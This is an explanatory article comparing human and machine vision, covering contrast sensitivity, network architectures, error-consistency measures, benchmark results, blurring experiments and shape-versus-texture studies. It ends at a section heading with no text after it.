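# How machine vision differs from human vision, and whether it can be understood on its own terms

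## How people and machines get from an image to a judgement

Machine vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are, or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Deep neural networks have dominated it since 2012. A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training sets these strengths, called weights, using examples. A vision model is a neural network trained to turn images into labels, descriptions or vectors (lists of numbers). Vision scientists compare these models with people partly to learn whether a network can serve as a theory of human sight, while engineers want to know when a network will fail.

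A person and a vision model may both label a photograph of a tabby on a sofa "cat" without reaching that answer in the same way. The person may have relied on the ears and the curve of the back, and the model on the fur, or even on the sofa if cats in its training photographs often lay on sofas. It would be better evidence of a shared method if both got the same other pictures wrong, if the same change to this picture altered both answers, or if both treated the cat as more similar to a fox than to a cushion. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue that equal accuracy is too weak a test because different methods can produce it, and that a model of human vision should also predict which images people get wrong.

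### Through the eye and the brain

Light from the photograph first passes through the cornea and lens, which blur it a little. Coarse variation in brightness gets through but fine variation loses contrast, so the eye acts as a low-pass filter. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark stripe pairs that fit into one degree of visual angle, which is about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. The spacing of the cones, the receptors for daylight vision, sets a further limit. *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length* puts this limit at about 65 cycles per degree on average where the cones are most tightly packed.

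That figure holds only for the fovea, the small central pit of the retina. The fovea takes up 1% or less of the retina but accounts for about half of the visual cortex, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*. *Exogeneous Spatial Cueing beyond the Near Periphery* reports that resolution 20 degrees away from the fovea is a tenth of what it is at the fovea. Peripheral vision is also subject to crowding, in which an object that is easy to recognise alone becomes hard to identify when others are close to it. A person looking at the far end of the sofa sees the cat as a coarse shape, and a few cushions near it may stop them from recognising it.

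An observer also needs contrast to see detail, and to measure how much, an experimenter shows a striped patch and lowers its contrast until the observer can no longer tell it from plain grey. Contrast is (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the luminances of the lightest and darkest points. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, the lowest contrast the observer can detect, so an observer who can just detect stripes at 0.5% contrast has a sensitivity of 200. The curve of sensitivity against cycles per degree is called the contrast sensitivity function.

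People's contrast sensitivity is highest for patterns of intermediate fineness and falls for finer and coarser ones. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...?*, place the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. They attribute the fall for finer patterns mainly to the optics of the eye. For coarser patterns, they point to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress one another. This damps gradual changes across the image, such as a lighting gradient, and so helps people recognise an object under different lights. *Contrast sensitivity reveals an oculomotor strategy for temporally encoding space* gives a different account, in which the known responses of retinal cells reproduce the human curve only when the calculation includes the constant small drift of the eyes.

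The curve also changes with viewing time. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that at 200 milliseconds, a common exposure in recognition experiments, the hump has shifted so far towards coarse detail that a simple blur approximates the curve well. Fine detail takes longer to see than coarse detail. In *"Time to See" in Infantile Nystagmus*, control participants needed about 700 milliseconds to make out stripes at the limit of their acuity.

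From the retina, the signal travels through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head. The ventral stream, the most important route for naming objects, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Cells in V1 respond to short edges at particular angles, cells in V4 to the curvature of boundaries, and cells in inferior temporal cortex to more complex shapes, as *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises. A second route, the dorsal stream, guides action, though newer work suggests that it also helps to recognise shape. Recognition is fast enough that people can report an animal in a scene 250 milliseconds after it appears, and *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* cites eye movements towards the right picture after 100 to 120 milliseconds. These speeds led several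 researchers to propose that a single forward sweep through the ventral stream is enough for basic object recognition.

The account of vision as a strict sequence of stages is probably too simple. Jacques, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, analysed recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 140 people who watched six images a second, every fifth one a face. In a strict hierarchy, the face-specific response should begin progressively later from back to front. It began between about 95 and 130 milliseconds in all regions, with no significant difference between them. Selectivity did increase towards the front, so, at least for faces, the results support the hierarchical account of selectivity but not of timing.

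Signals also run backwards and sideways. To isolate this feedback, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, flashed one of 24 object pictures and followed it after either 17 or 600 milliseconds with a mask, a sequence of meaningless textures. The early mask disrupts feedback and is usually assumed to spare the first forward sweep. They then trained classifiers to tell from electrical activity at the scalp which picture a participant had seen. From about 120 milliseconds on, classifiers trained on one masking condition performed poorly on the other, with the greatest loss at about 200 milliseconds, because feedback had altered the form of the brain's code for the object. Feedback probably matters more when an object is partly hidden, since *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition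 by explaining-away* notes that responses to such objects come 50 to 100 milliseconds later.

In natural viewing, the eyes jump every 200 to 250 milliseconds, and where they land depends on the task. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes a person making a peanut butter sandwich who looks almost only at the jar, the knife, the bread and the hands. People retain little from one fixation to the next, perhaps three or four objects in abstract form, and they often miss large changes that happen during an eye movement.

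What a person sees in a picture depends on the viewing conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people two-option questions about 960 images under four viewing conditions. Participants answered 66.9% of questions correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time.

### Through a network

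The model starts from a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The grid is as dense at the corners as at the centre.

A convolutional network processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, say three pixels by three, that the network applies at every position. At position (i, j) it computes

y(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i+u, j+v, c)),

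where x is the input, w the weights, b a constant, and the sum runs over the nine positions and all the colour channels. The result is a map of where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Because the network shrinks the maps along the way, units in later layers depend on larger and larger parts of the picture. A final layer turns the last set of numbers into one score per class. AlexNet, an eight-layer network of this kind, trained on 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 classes with an error rate of 16.4%. The best rate of the year before had been 25.8%, and the result turned computer vision over to deep networks.

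A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches. If the patches are 16 by 16 pixels, there are 196 of them, each holding 768 numbers. The network converts each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a code for its position. In each layer, it learns how to compute a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each token. It then updates every token using a weighted average of all the value vectors. When updating token i, the weight on token j's value vector is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The first layer can therefore combine information from the patch with the ear and the patch with the tail, which takes many layers in a convolutional network with small filters.

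Either way, the image ends up as a vector. A representation is the pattern of numbers that a network produces for an image at any layer, including the last. In a brain, it is the pattern of activity. A feature is a property of the image that a network detects and uses. Some features have names, such as "diagonal edge", but nothing in the training requires a feature to have one.

Standard vision models do all this in one forward pass, without a fovea or repeated glimpses. These are design choices. *Active Vision Transformers* (2026) converts an ordinary transformer into one that takes successive glimpses of about 100 tokens, with fine patches near a fixation point and coarse ones further out, and stores the results in a memory. Standard models also lack feedback, so their machinery differs from that of human vision, but they may still perform the same computation. Wichmann and Geirhos point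 out that a deep enough feedforward network can compute anything that a network with feedback computes in a finite time.

Kang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model that take in a question as well as an image. Dual encoders turn the image and the text into vectors separately and then compare them, so the image vector is the same whatever the question. Autoregressive vision-language models feed the image tokens into a language model together with the question.

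Cai and colleagues tested whether 45 networks share the human curve for contrast. They gave each network a faintly striped patch and a plain grey one, and used the angle between the two resulting vectors as a stand-in for perceived difference. No network's smallest detectable differences followed the human curve. DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, came closest to people over the whole set of tests, and its response had a hump somewhat like the human one. OpenCLIP, which was trained on images with captions, responded erratically across frequencies. The networks matched people better on contrast masking, where one pattern makes another harder to detect.

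Earlier studies had found human-like contrast sensitivity curves in networks. Cai and colleagues object that those studies trained an extra classifier to judge contrast, which built part of the result into the method. Their own method also has a weakness, because it assumes 60 pixels per degree and a different figure would shift every model's curve sideways. Models that can answer in words do not match people either. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the curves varied widely between models, and most fell below the human curve for coarse patterns.

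### What training adds, and where people come in

An untrained network of either design has random weights and outputs nonsense. There are three common ways to train one.

When a network is trained with labels, people supply the correct class for each photograph. The network outputs a probability p for that class, and training repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce −log p. People also write the list of classes, so the network has to sort photographs into categories that people chose.

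A network trained on images alone gets its training signal from the images themselves. One method hides some patches of an image and trains the network to predict what is missing. Another, self-distillation, gives two copies of a network different crops of the same photograph and trains one copy to match the other's output. DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, were trained by self-distillation.

Some systems train an image encoder and a text encoder together on images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known example, takes a batch of photographs with their captions and learns to make the vectors of true pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To classify the tabby, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on, and picks the most similar. Much of the vision in current chatbots comes from this kind of training. *A Strong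 Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked image encoders by how well a language model performed with them, and versions of SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, took the top places. People contribute to this training through the captions, which record what somebody thought worth mentioning.

Training on images alone does not entirely avoid this, because people still take the photographs and choose which ones to keep. Wichmann and Geirhos mention animal pictures in which a wide aperture keeps the animal sharp and blurs the background, which gives a network a clue that has little to do with animals. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how the makers of DINOv2 began with curated collections, including the labelled set ImageNet-22k and a set of landmarks, and searched a pool of 1.2 billion web images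 for close matches, ending with 142 million images.

The choice of training images matters a good deal. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the same training on raw and on selected images. Accuracy at identifying species was 70.1% with raw images and 86.0% with images chosen for their similarity to curated ones. Images selected by automatic clustering gave 81.3%, so much of the gain seems to come from using a balanced set of images, and only some of it from the collections people curated.

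### Two aims

Comparing these routes can help researchers to model human vision or to build a system that sees well enough for a job. A model of human vision should recognise what people recognise, fail where they fail and help to explain why. Wichmann and Geirhos make a related distinction between a model, which embodies a theory and is of scientific interest in itself, and a tool, which is a means to an end.

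The same property can make a network better as a model of human vision and worse as a practical tool, or the reverse. For example, a network that misses the same tumours as radiologists is a better model of radiologists but a worse second reader. Many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, which is a serious fault in a theory of human vision, but how much it matters to an engineer depends on the images the system will be used on. Wolff and colleagues blurred test images before passing them to a version of CLIP, which made its answers much more like people's but lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

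For some years, networks that scored better on benchmarks also predicted primate behaviour and brain activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that on three benchmarks this improvement in prediction has levelled off, and in places reversed, as networks reach or pass human accuracy.

### Three meanings of "on its own terms"

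Because human and machine vision serve different purposes, some people say that machine vision should be understood on its own terms. They may be making any of three claims, and one can accept one of these and reject the others.

One view is that a machine vision system should be judged by how well it does its task. A cat detector is good if it finds cats in the pictures it will be used on, with an acceptable level of error, whether or not it resembles human vision. Someone can hold this view without looking inside a network. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) takes this view of charts. It proposes finding out which designs machines read most reliably, because rules drawn from experiments on human perception may not apply to machines.

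An investigator can also look inside the network and describe it using the distinctions it makes, rather than searching for a list of human concepts such as "ear" and "whisker". The investigator starts by finding out which images the network treats as alike, which features it responds to, and what changes when someone switches a feature off. Names may come later, and most of the features may turn out to be easy to name.

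*Understand the system with no translation into human concepts.* This goes much further, since it means an investigator could understand a feature for which no adequate human concept exists. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish experimental identification from semantic interpretation. They developed the distinction for language models but meant it to extend to learned representations in general. Experimental identification means locating an internal distinction, measuring when it is active and manipulating it to establish what it does. Semantic interpretation means saying what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues hold that the first is possible without the second. Suppose the "cat" answer depended on a feature that researchers could switch on and off, with effects they could predict on any photograph, but nobody could say what it picked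 out in the picture. Anyone defending the third claim has to settle whether those researchers would understand the feature.

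## Comparing mistakes on the same pictures

Suppose a person and a vision model label the same 100 photographs and each get 80 right. They may have missed the same 20 photographs, or each missed a different 20. Their accuracy is the same either way, but only in the first case do the same things make a photograph hard for both.

Averages over many pictures can hide differences between the mistakes of networks and people. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected more than a million responses from 1,472 people and five macaques, who glimpsed a picture and then chose between two objects, such as a zebra and a dog. When the researchers pooled all the pictures of each object, convolutional networks confused the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did. But when they compared single pictures,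 no network could account for which pictures of a zebra, for example, the primates found hard, and simple changes to the networks did not help.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the measure that most later studies use. Error consistency is how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone predict. The formula is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters:

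κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Observed agreement is the share of images on which they agree. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if they erred independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means they agree less than that. Shared successes count too, but *Beyond accuracy* justifies the name by arguing that accurate observers share most successes anyway, so their few errors provide most of the information.

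For example, a person and a model label the same 100 images. The person gets 20 wrong and the model gets 10 wrong, including 5 that they both get wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 images, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so expected agreement is 0.74. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

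The highest value kappa could have taken here is about 0.62, so the score is not as low as it looks. If all 10 of the model's errors had fallen on images that the person also got wrong, the person would still have made 10 errors that the model did not. Observed agreement would have been 0.90, and kappa 0.16 / 0.26. Unequal accuracy therefore limits the score, however alike the errors are. An observer who makes no errors has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes some.

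*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. Otherwise, kappa is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on who copies whom. In the example above, 0.23 could mean that the model copied the person on 19% of the images, or that the person copied the model on 33%. The factor equals 1 if the observer being copied gets exactly half the images right, so when people are the reference, the test would ideally be that hard for them. As a working rule, Klein and colleagues suggest an accuracy of about 75% and at least 1,000 trials per observer.

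In the first results with this measure, the average kappa on 160 line drawings was 0.32 between two people, 0.55 between two convolutional networks, and close to zero between a person and a network. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that was then a leading model of the ventral stream. Its errors were much like those of an ordinary feedforward network.

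### The 2021 benchmark

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a larger test, called model-vs-human. The researchers collected 85,120 responses from 90 people in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask to limit feedback in the brain, and the person chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same images to 52 models.

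The images came in 17 sets. Five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve contained distorted photographs, usually at several strengths of distortion. The distortions included blur, noise, low contrast, rotation, missing or false colours, removed coarse detail, and several kinds of scrambling and local warping.

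Until then, distortion had usually hurt networks much more than people. The best models of 2021 matched or beat people on most of the sets, mainly because engineers had trained them on far more images, up to 940 million instead of about one million. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and the images with conflicting shape and texture. People might have done better on every set with more time to look.

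The models' errors did not become human-like to the same extent. On the five sets where people were more accurate, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people, but on the other twelve, more accurate models were no more consistent with people. This difference may be partly arithmetic, because the highest possible kappa rises as a model approaches human accuracy from below and falls once the model passes it. Klein and colleagues object that the benchmark included many comparisons between observers of very different accuracy, which had to produce a low kappa.

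Networks with different designs and training methods made similar errors, and arithmetic does not explain why they agreed so well. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that they had learned the same shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change. Two findings support this. Copies of one network trained on different image sets agreed less than different networks trained on the same set, and a flexible transformer agreed with a standard network more than a deliberately restricted network did.

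CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, came closest to people, but it is hard to tell which of its makers' choices were responsible. The amount of data was probably not enough by itself, since Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, easily beat people on accuracy but scored poorly on error consistency. To test whether better labels had made CLIP more robust, the researchers had it relabel 1.3 million photographs and trained a standard network on the new labels, but this network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels.

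These rankings are uncertain because, with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for a single kappa spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues resampled the data thousands of times and found that the gap remained, but they could not distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their likeness to primate vision. Below the leader in error consistency, any other model in the top ten could have ranked second. Showing that one network is slightly more human-like than another on this measure usually requires more data than anyone has collected.

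### Distortions on which models win

The 2021 distortions are no longer very different from what the largest models are trained on, because web photographs contain plenty of blur and digital corruption. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduced new distortions that were unlikely to appear in such models' training data, and compared the models with people across 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Their error consistency with people varied between 0 and 0.4.

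Robustness to distortion used to be the standard example of an ability that networks lacked and people had. It no longer distinguishes the two in general, though a particular model may still fail on a particular distortion. Greater robustness is useful to engineers, but *LAION-C* interprets further gains on its test as a sign of less human-like vision.

### What blurring changes

Until 2026, Imagen, a model trained to generate pictures from text, had the highest published error consistency with people, 0.31. To classify a picture with such a model, researchers add noise to the picture, have the model try to remove the noise once for each candidate label, and choose the label that helps most. Jaini and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that generative training might be why Imagen was so human-like. This would have mattered beyond Imagen, because some theories hold that the brain also recognises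 things by generating predictions and checking them against the input.

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, while most of the other models receive 224 by 224. They took a version of OpenCLIP, which is not a generative model, and tested it without retraining on images with the fine detail removed.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
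|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images alone raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, and a Gaussian blur with a width of 2.5 pixels raised it further. This left a gap of 0.06 to the agreement between people, compared with 0.12 for Imagen. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture when the two conflict. Stronger blur kept raising shape bias, as expected when texture disappears, but beyond a certain point error consistency fell. Wolff and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all the other models they tried.

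They also used an optimisation procedure to search for the filter that made OpenCLIP's errors most like people's. The resulting filter mostly kept coarse detail and gave a kappa of 0.38. This is weaker evidence than the plain blur result, because they fitted and tested the filter on the same images.

Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring helps because it gives the network something closer to what reaches the visual cortex. People in the benchmark saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and at that exposure a simple blur approximates human contrast sensitivity. The Gaussian that best fits the human curve has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the one that worked best on OpenCLIP. When Wolff and colleagues used the human curve itself as the filter, kappa was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur. Their explanation relies partly on earlier reports that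 networks share the human contrast curve for unlimited viewing, which would mean that only the short exposure needs correcting. Cai and colleagues found no network that followed the human curve, which gives reason to doubt that part of the explanation.

The experiment shows that Imagen's score can be explained without generative training, so the score is not evidence that the brain works by generating images. Generative training may still contribute to the score, because the experiment compares Imagen with a different model, not with a version of Imagen that keeps full resolution.

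Blurring also reduced accuracy, and Wolff and colleagues worked out how much of that loss was unavoidable. Using the recorded human responses, they calculated the highest error consistency that any set of answers could achieve at each level of accuracy. This maximum peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67%, and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak is higher than the error consistency of 0.43 between people because a model that fails on the images most people fail on can agree with each person more than people agree with one another. No model can therefore achieve the highest possible score on this benchmark for both accuracy and similarity to people. Wolff and colleagues think the formula is only part of the reason for this conflict, since a machine that sees better than people must be using features that people do not use.

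### Whether the difference arises early or late

Networks may resemble the first sweep of signals through the ventral stream, with people differing from them only later, through feedback, memory or reasoning. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, call this the reconciliation hypothesis, because it would reconcile the networks' success at predicting brain activity with their failure to predict people's errors. If it is right, people should agree with networks most when they have very little time.

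The experimenters showed images for six durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed each image with a mask, and gave people 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen. Ten networks labelled the same images. Undistorted photographs were too easy for a reliable comparison. If two observers are both right on 96 images, both wrong on one, and split on two, their kappa is 0.49, and one more shared error raises it to 0.66. The main comparisons therefore used images with added noise or blur.

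People who saw a picture for only 17 milliseconds were right about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Agreement between people and networks rose with viewing time rather than peaking at short exposures, and it never exceeded 0.4, the level known from earlier work. Even at 17 milliseconds, people agreed with one another more than with the networks. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann conclude that late processing is unlikely to be the source of the disagreement.

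This test of the hypothesis is limited by the newer networks' high accuracy, which averaged about 85% on the distorted images. Kappa between an observer who is 40% accurate and one who is 85% accurate cannot exceed about 0.21, so an early peak with those networks had little room to appear at 17 milliseconds. The limit rises at longer exposures as people become more accurate, so the absence of a peak there is more informative. The experimenters also could not rule out feedback entirely. The median response came 694 milliseconds after the image appeared, and tapping a highlighted button alone took 367 milliseconds, which leaves about 300 milliseconds for seeing and deciding.

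A difference early in visual processing would fit the blurring result, since standard networks have no equivalent of the filtering that happens before an image reaches the cortex.

### Ordering distortions by human difficulty

A setting for blur and a setting for noise have no common scale, and an average over all strengths of a distortion mixes easy images with hopeless ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reorganised the model-vs-human data by how hard people found each condition. Their score for a distortion is

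(mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on clean images) / standard deviation of logit accuracy on clean images,

where the logit of an accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). The more negative the score, the harder the distortion is for people.

The scores fell into four groups. The first contained clean and barely distorted images, the second moderate distortions, the third severe distortions, and the fourth conditions in which people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the fourth group out of the model comparison because agreement between observers who are all guessing is meaningless. Difficulty predicted human errors better than the type of distortion did, as different distortions of similar difficulty tended to produce similar confusions.

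Models trained on images and text together were the most consistently close to people. Convolutional networks were closer than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but the order reversed under severe distortion. There, the convolutional networks' agreement with people on blurred and noisy images dropped almost to zero. A single average would have hidden this reversal. It is less clear that design caused it, because the two families also differ in training, and the "transformers" group included EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

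Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong label, which error consistency does not capture. When contrast was severely reduced, people largely agreed on which images were hard but gave different wrong answers. Under moderate distortion, some models came close to the human level of agreement on wrong labels. On the two measures taken together, no model came near the agreement between people.

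### Pictures with no right answer

Error consistency works only if each image has a correct label. Ambiguous pictures have none, but we can still compare where two observers place the boundary between categories. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures intermediate between a duck and a rabbit. They mixed CLIP's vectors for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" and gave the mixture to an image generator. The rabbit's share of the mixture, α, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals, and eight classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs labelled the same pictures.

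For each observer, the researchers fitted a curve of roughly this form:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − m))).

Here m is the mixture at which the two answers are equally likely, and β controls how abruptly the answers change around it. People's average m was between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how closely the generator had followed the text. The classifiers' average was between 0.36 and 0.46, so they needed less rabbit in the mixture to answer "rabbit". Most of them also switched more abruptly than people did, though AlexNet, the oldest, did not when the generator followed the text closely. With elephants and rabbits, people were again nearer the midpoint than the classifiers were, but the classifiers' shift from the midpoint was smaller than before, and AlexNet favoured "elephant".

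The midpoint is halfway between two of CLIP's vectors, so it isn't necessarily the right place to divide ducks from rabbits. The difference between people and classifiers doesn't depend on the midpoint, but it may depend on the labels. ImageNet has no general class for ducks. Hu and colleagues used its classes for drakes and red-breasted mergansers, against three classes for rabbits and hares, and a vaguely duck-like picture may fit neither duck class well. All eight classifiers also learned from the same photographs and categories, which could explain why their boundaries were similar despite their different designs. The results therefore don't show where the boundary would be for a model trained on captions.

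### Shared errors and shared methods

A network that reached the human level of error consistency might still recognise objects differently from people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann argue that similar errors are necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always return the same result, so nobody could tell them apart by their output.

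Almost any method would fail on some pictures, such as one of a dog with only its tail in view. Wrong labels also produce shared errors, because a person and a model who both name the object correctly are both marked wrong. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann checked 788 undistorted photographs that people had misclassified in an earlier experiment and found problems with the label in at least 74. Removing such images from the 2021 data lowered the average kappa between people only from 0.43 to 0.40, so bad labels account for little of the agreement between people in that data.

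A low kappa can also mislead. Two people with the same strategy who err only through lapses of attention will share no more errors than expected by chance. The measure is informative only if some images are harder than others and these differences cause most of the errors. Kappa also depends on which images the experimenter chose. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann compared a standard network with a transformer trained by CLIP's method and found a kappa of 0.67 on one large set of ImageNet photographs and 0.0 on another, which came from the photographs used to train the standard network.

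Blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with people by about a third, even though its weights were unchanged and it had learned nothing new. The blur must have changed which features the network could use, presumably by removing fine texture, but kappa doesn't show which features a model uses. To find out, an experimenter has to make two properties of a picture suggest different answers and see which one the model follows.

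## Experiments that separate shape from texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. In this cue-conflict test, an observer's answer of "cat" counts as following shape, "elephant" as following texture, and anything else as neither.

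People's shape bias on these pictures was about 0.96. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a shape bias of 0.22 after ordinary training on ImageNet photographs. Training the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label, raised its shape bias to 0.81. These results suggested that networks recognise objects mainly by texture but can be trained to rely more on shape. Later experiments have complicated both conclusions.

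### What shape bias leaves out

Written as a formula,

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that match neither cue drop out of the calculation. Suppose two networks each label 1,200 cue-conflict images:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Shape answers as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0.60 | 50% |
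| Second network | 60 | 40 | 1,100 | 0.60 | 5% |

The two networks get the same score, although the second recognises almost nothing. A network that guessed at random would score about 0.50, since it would be as likely to pick the shape label as the texture label.

The score also rises when a network gets worse at recognising texture. If the first network lost 300 of its 400 texture answers and gained no shape answers, its shape bias would rise from 0.60 to 0.86. Heavy blurring can have this effect. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) criticises the score for this reason, and adds that a good vision system should use both cues when both help. A high shape bias is therefore not a goal in itself for an engineer. A network meant to model human vision should still match the human preference for shape,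 but it must also match the human ability to recognise shapes, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### Silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, put shape and texture in conflict by filling the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of other things. For example, they gave a teapot the dimples of a golf ball and a camel the stripes of a zebra. VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, then chose among its 1,000 classes for each picture. Its first choice matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four, and neither for 31. These nine matches give a near-even shape bias of 0.56, but on average the network ranked the correct shape label 209th, whereas people in pilot studies named the shapes readily.

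The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

The false textures may have hidden shape information that the network could otherwise have used, so Baker and colleagues tried pictures with less misleading surfaces. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines, and it often named other glass or metal things. It also got all 40 outline drawings wrong. For 14 of them, its first or second choice was "envelope", presumably because an envelope is also white with thin dark lines. It did much better with plain black silhouettes, naming 12 of 40 correctly and including the right label in its top five choices for another eight. The number with the right label in the top five fell from 20 to nine when the silhouettes were red (the top five for a red cannon included "fire engine")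 and to seven when they were white on black.

Baker and colleagues suspected that the contour information VGG-19 used came from short stretches, such as the curve of a French horn, rather than from the shape of the whole object. This would also explain the advantage for manufactured objects, whose individual parts are often distinctive. They tested the idea on six silhouettes. First they rearranged the parts of each object, keeping most of the local edges. The correct label stayed in the network's top five for five of the six, while people who saw the pictures for one second identified only 28% of the rearranged objects, compared with 97% of intact ones. Then they restored the overall shape but gave it a jagged, sawtooth edge. People still identified the objects easily, but the network could not classify them correctly.

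Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have no access to global shape, but six objects are too few to support so strong a claim. The network also gave the correct label more than twice as much probability, on average, when the silhouette was intact as when its parts were rearranged. It isn't clear whether this difference came from the loss of the overall shape or from the new edges where the parts had been rejoined.

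Baker and Elder ran a larger version of the experiment in 2022. They cut animal silhouettes in two across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear altered this way, for example, keeps its local contours but loses its overall shape. The change made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. Elder warns in York University's release *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) that the networks' way of recognising objects could be dangerous in real applications. Doshi and colleagues point out, however, that the flip does not alter a symmetrical shape, and that plain black figures can hide small changes in how the parts fit together.

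### Whether networks prefer texture at all

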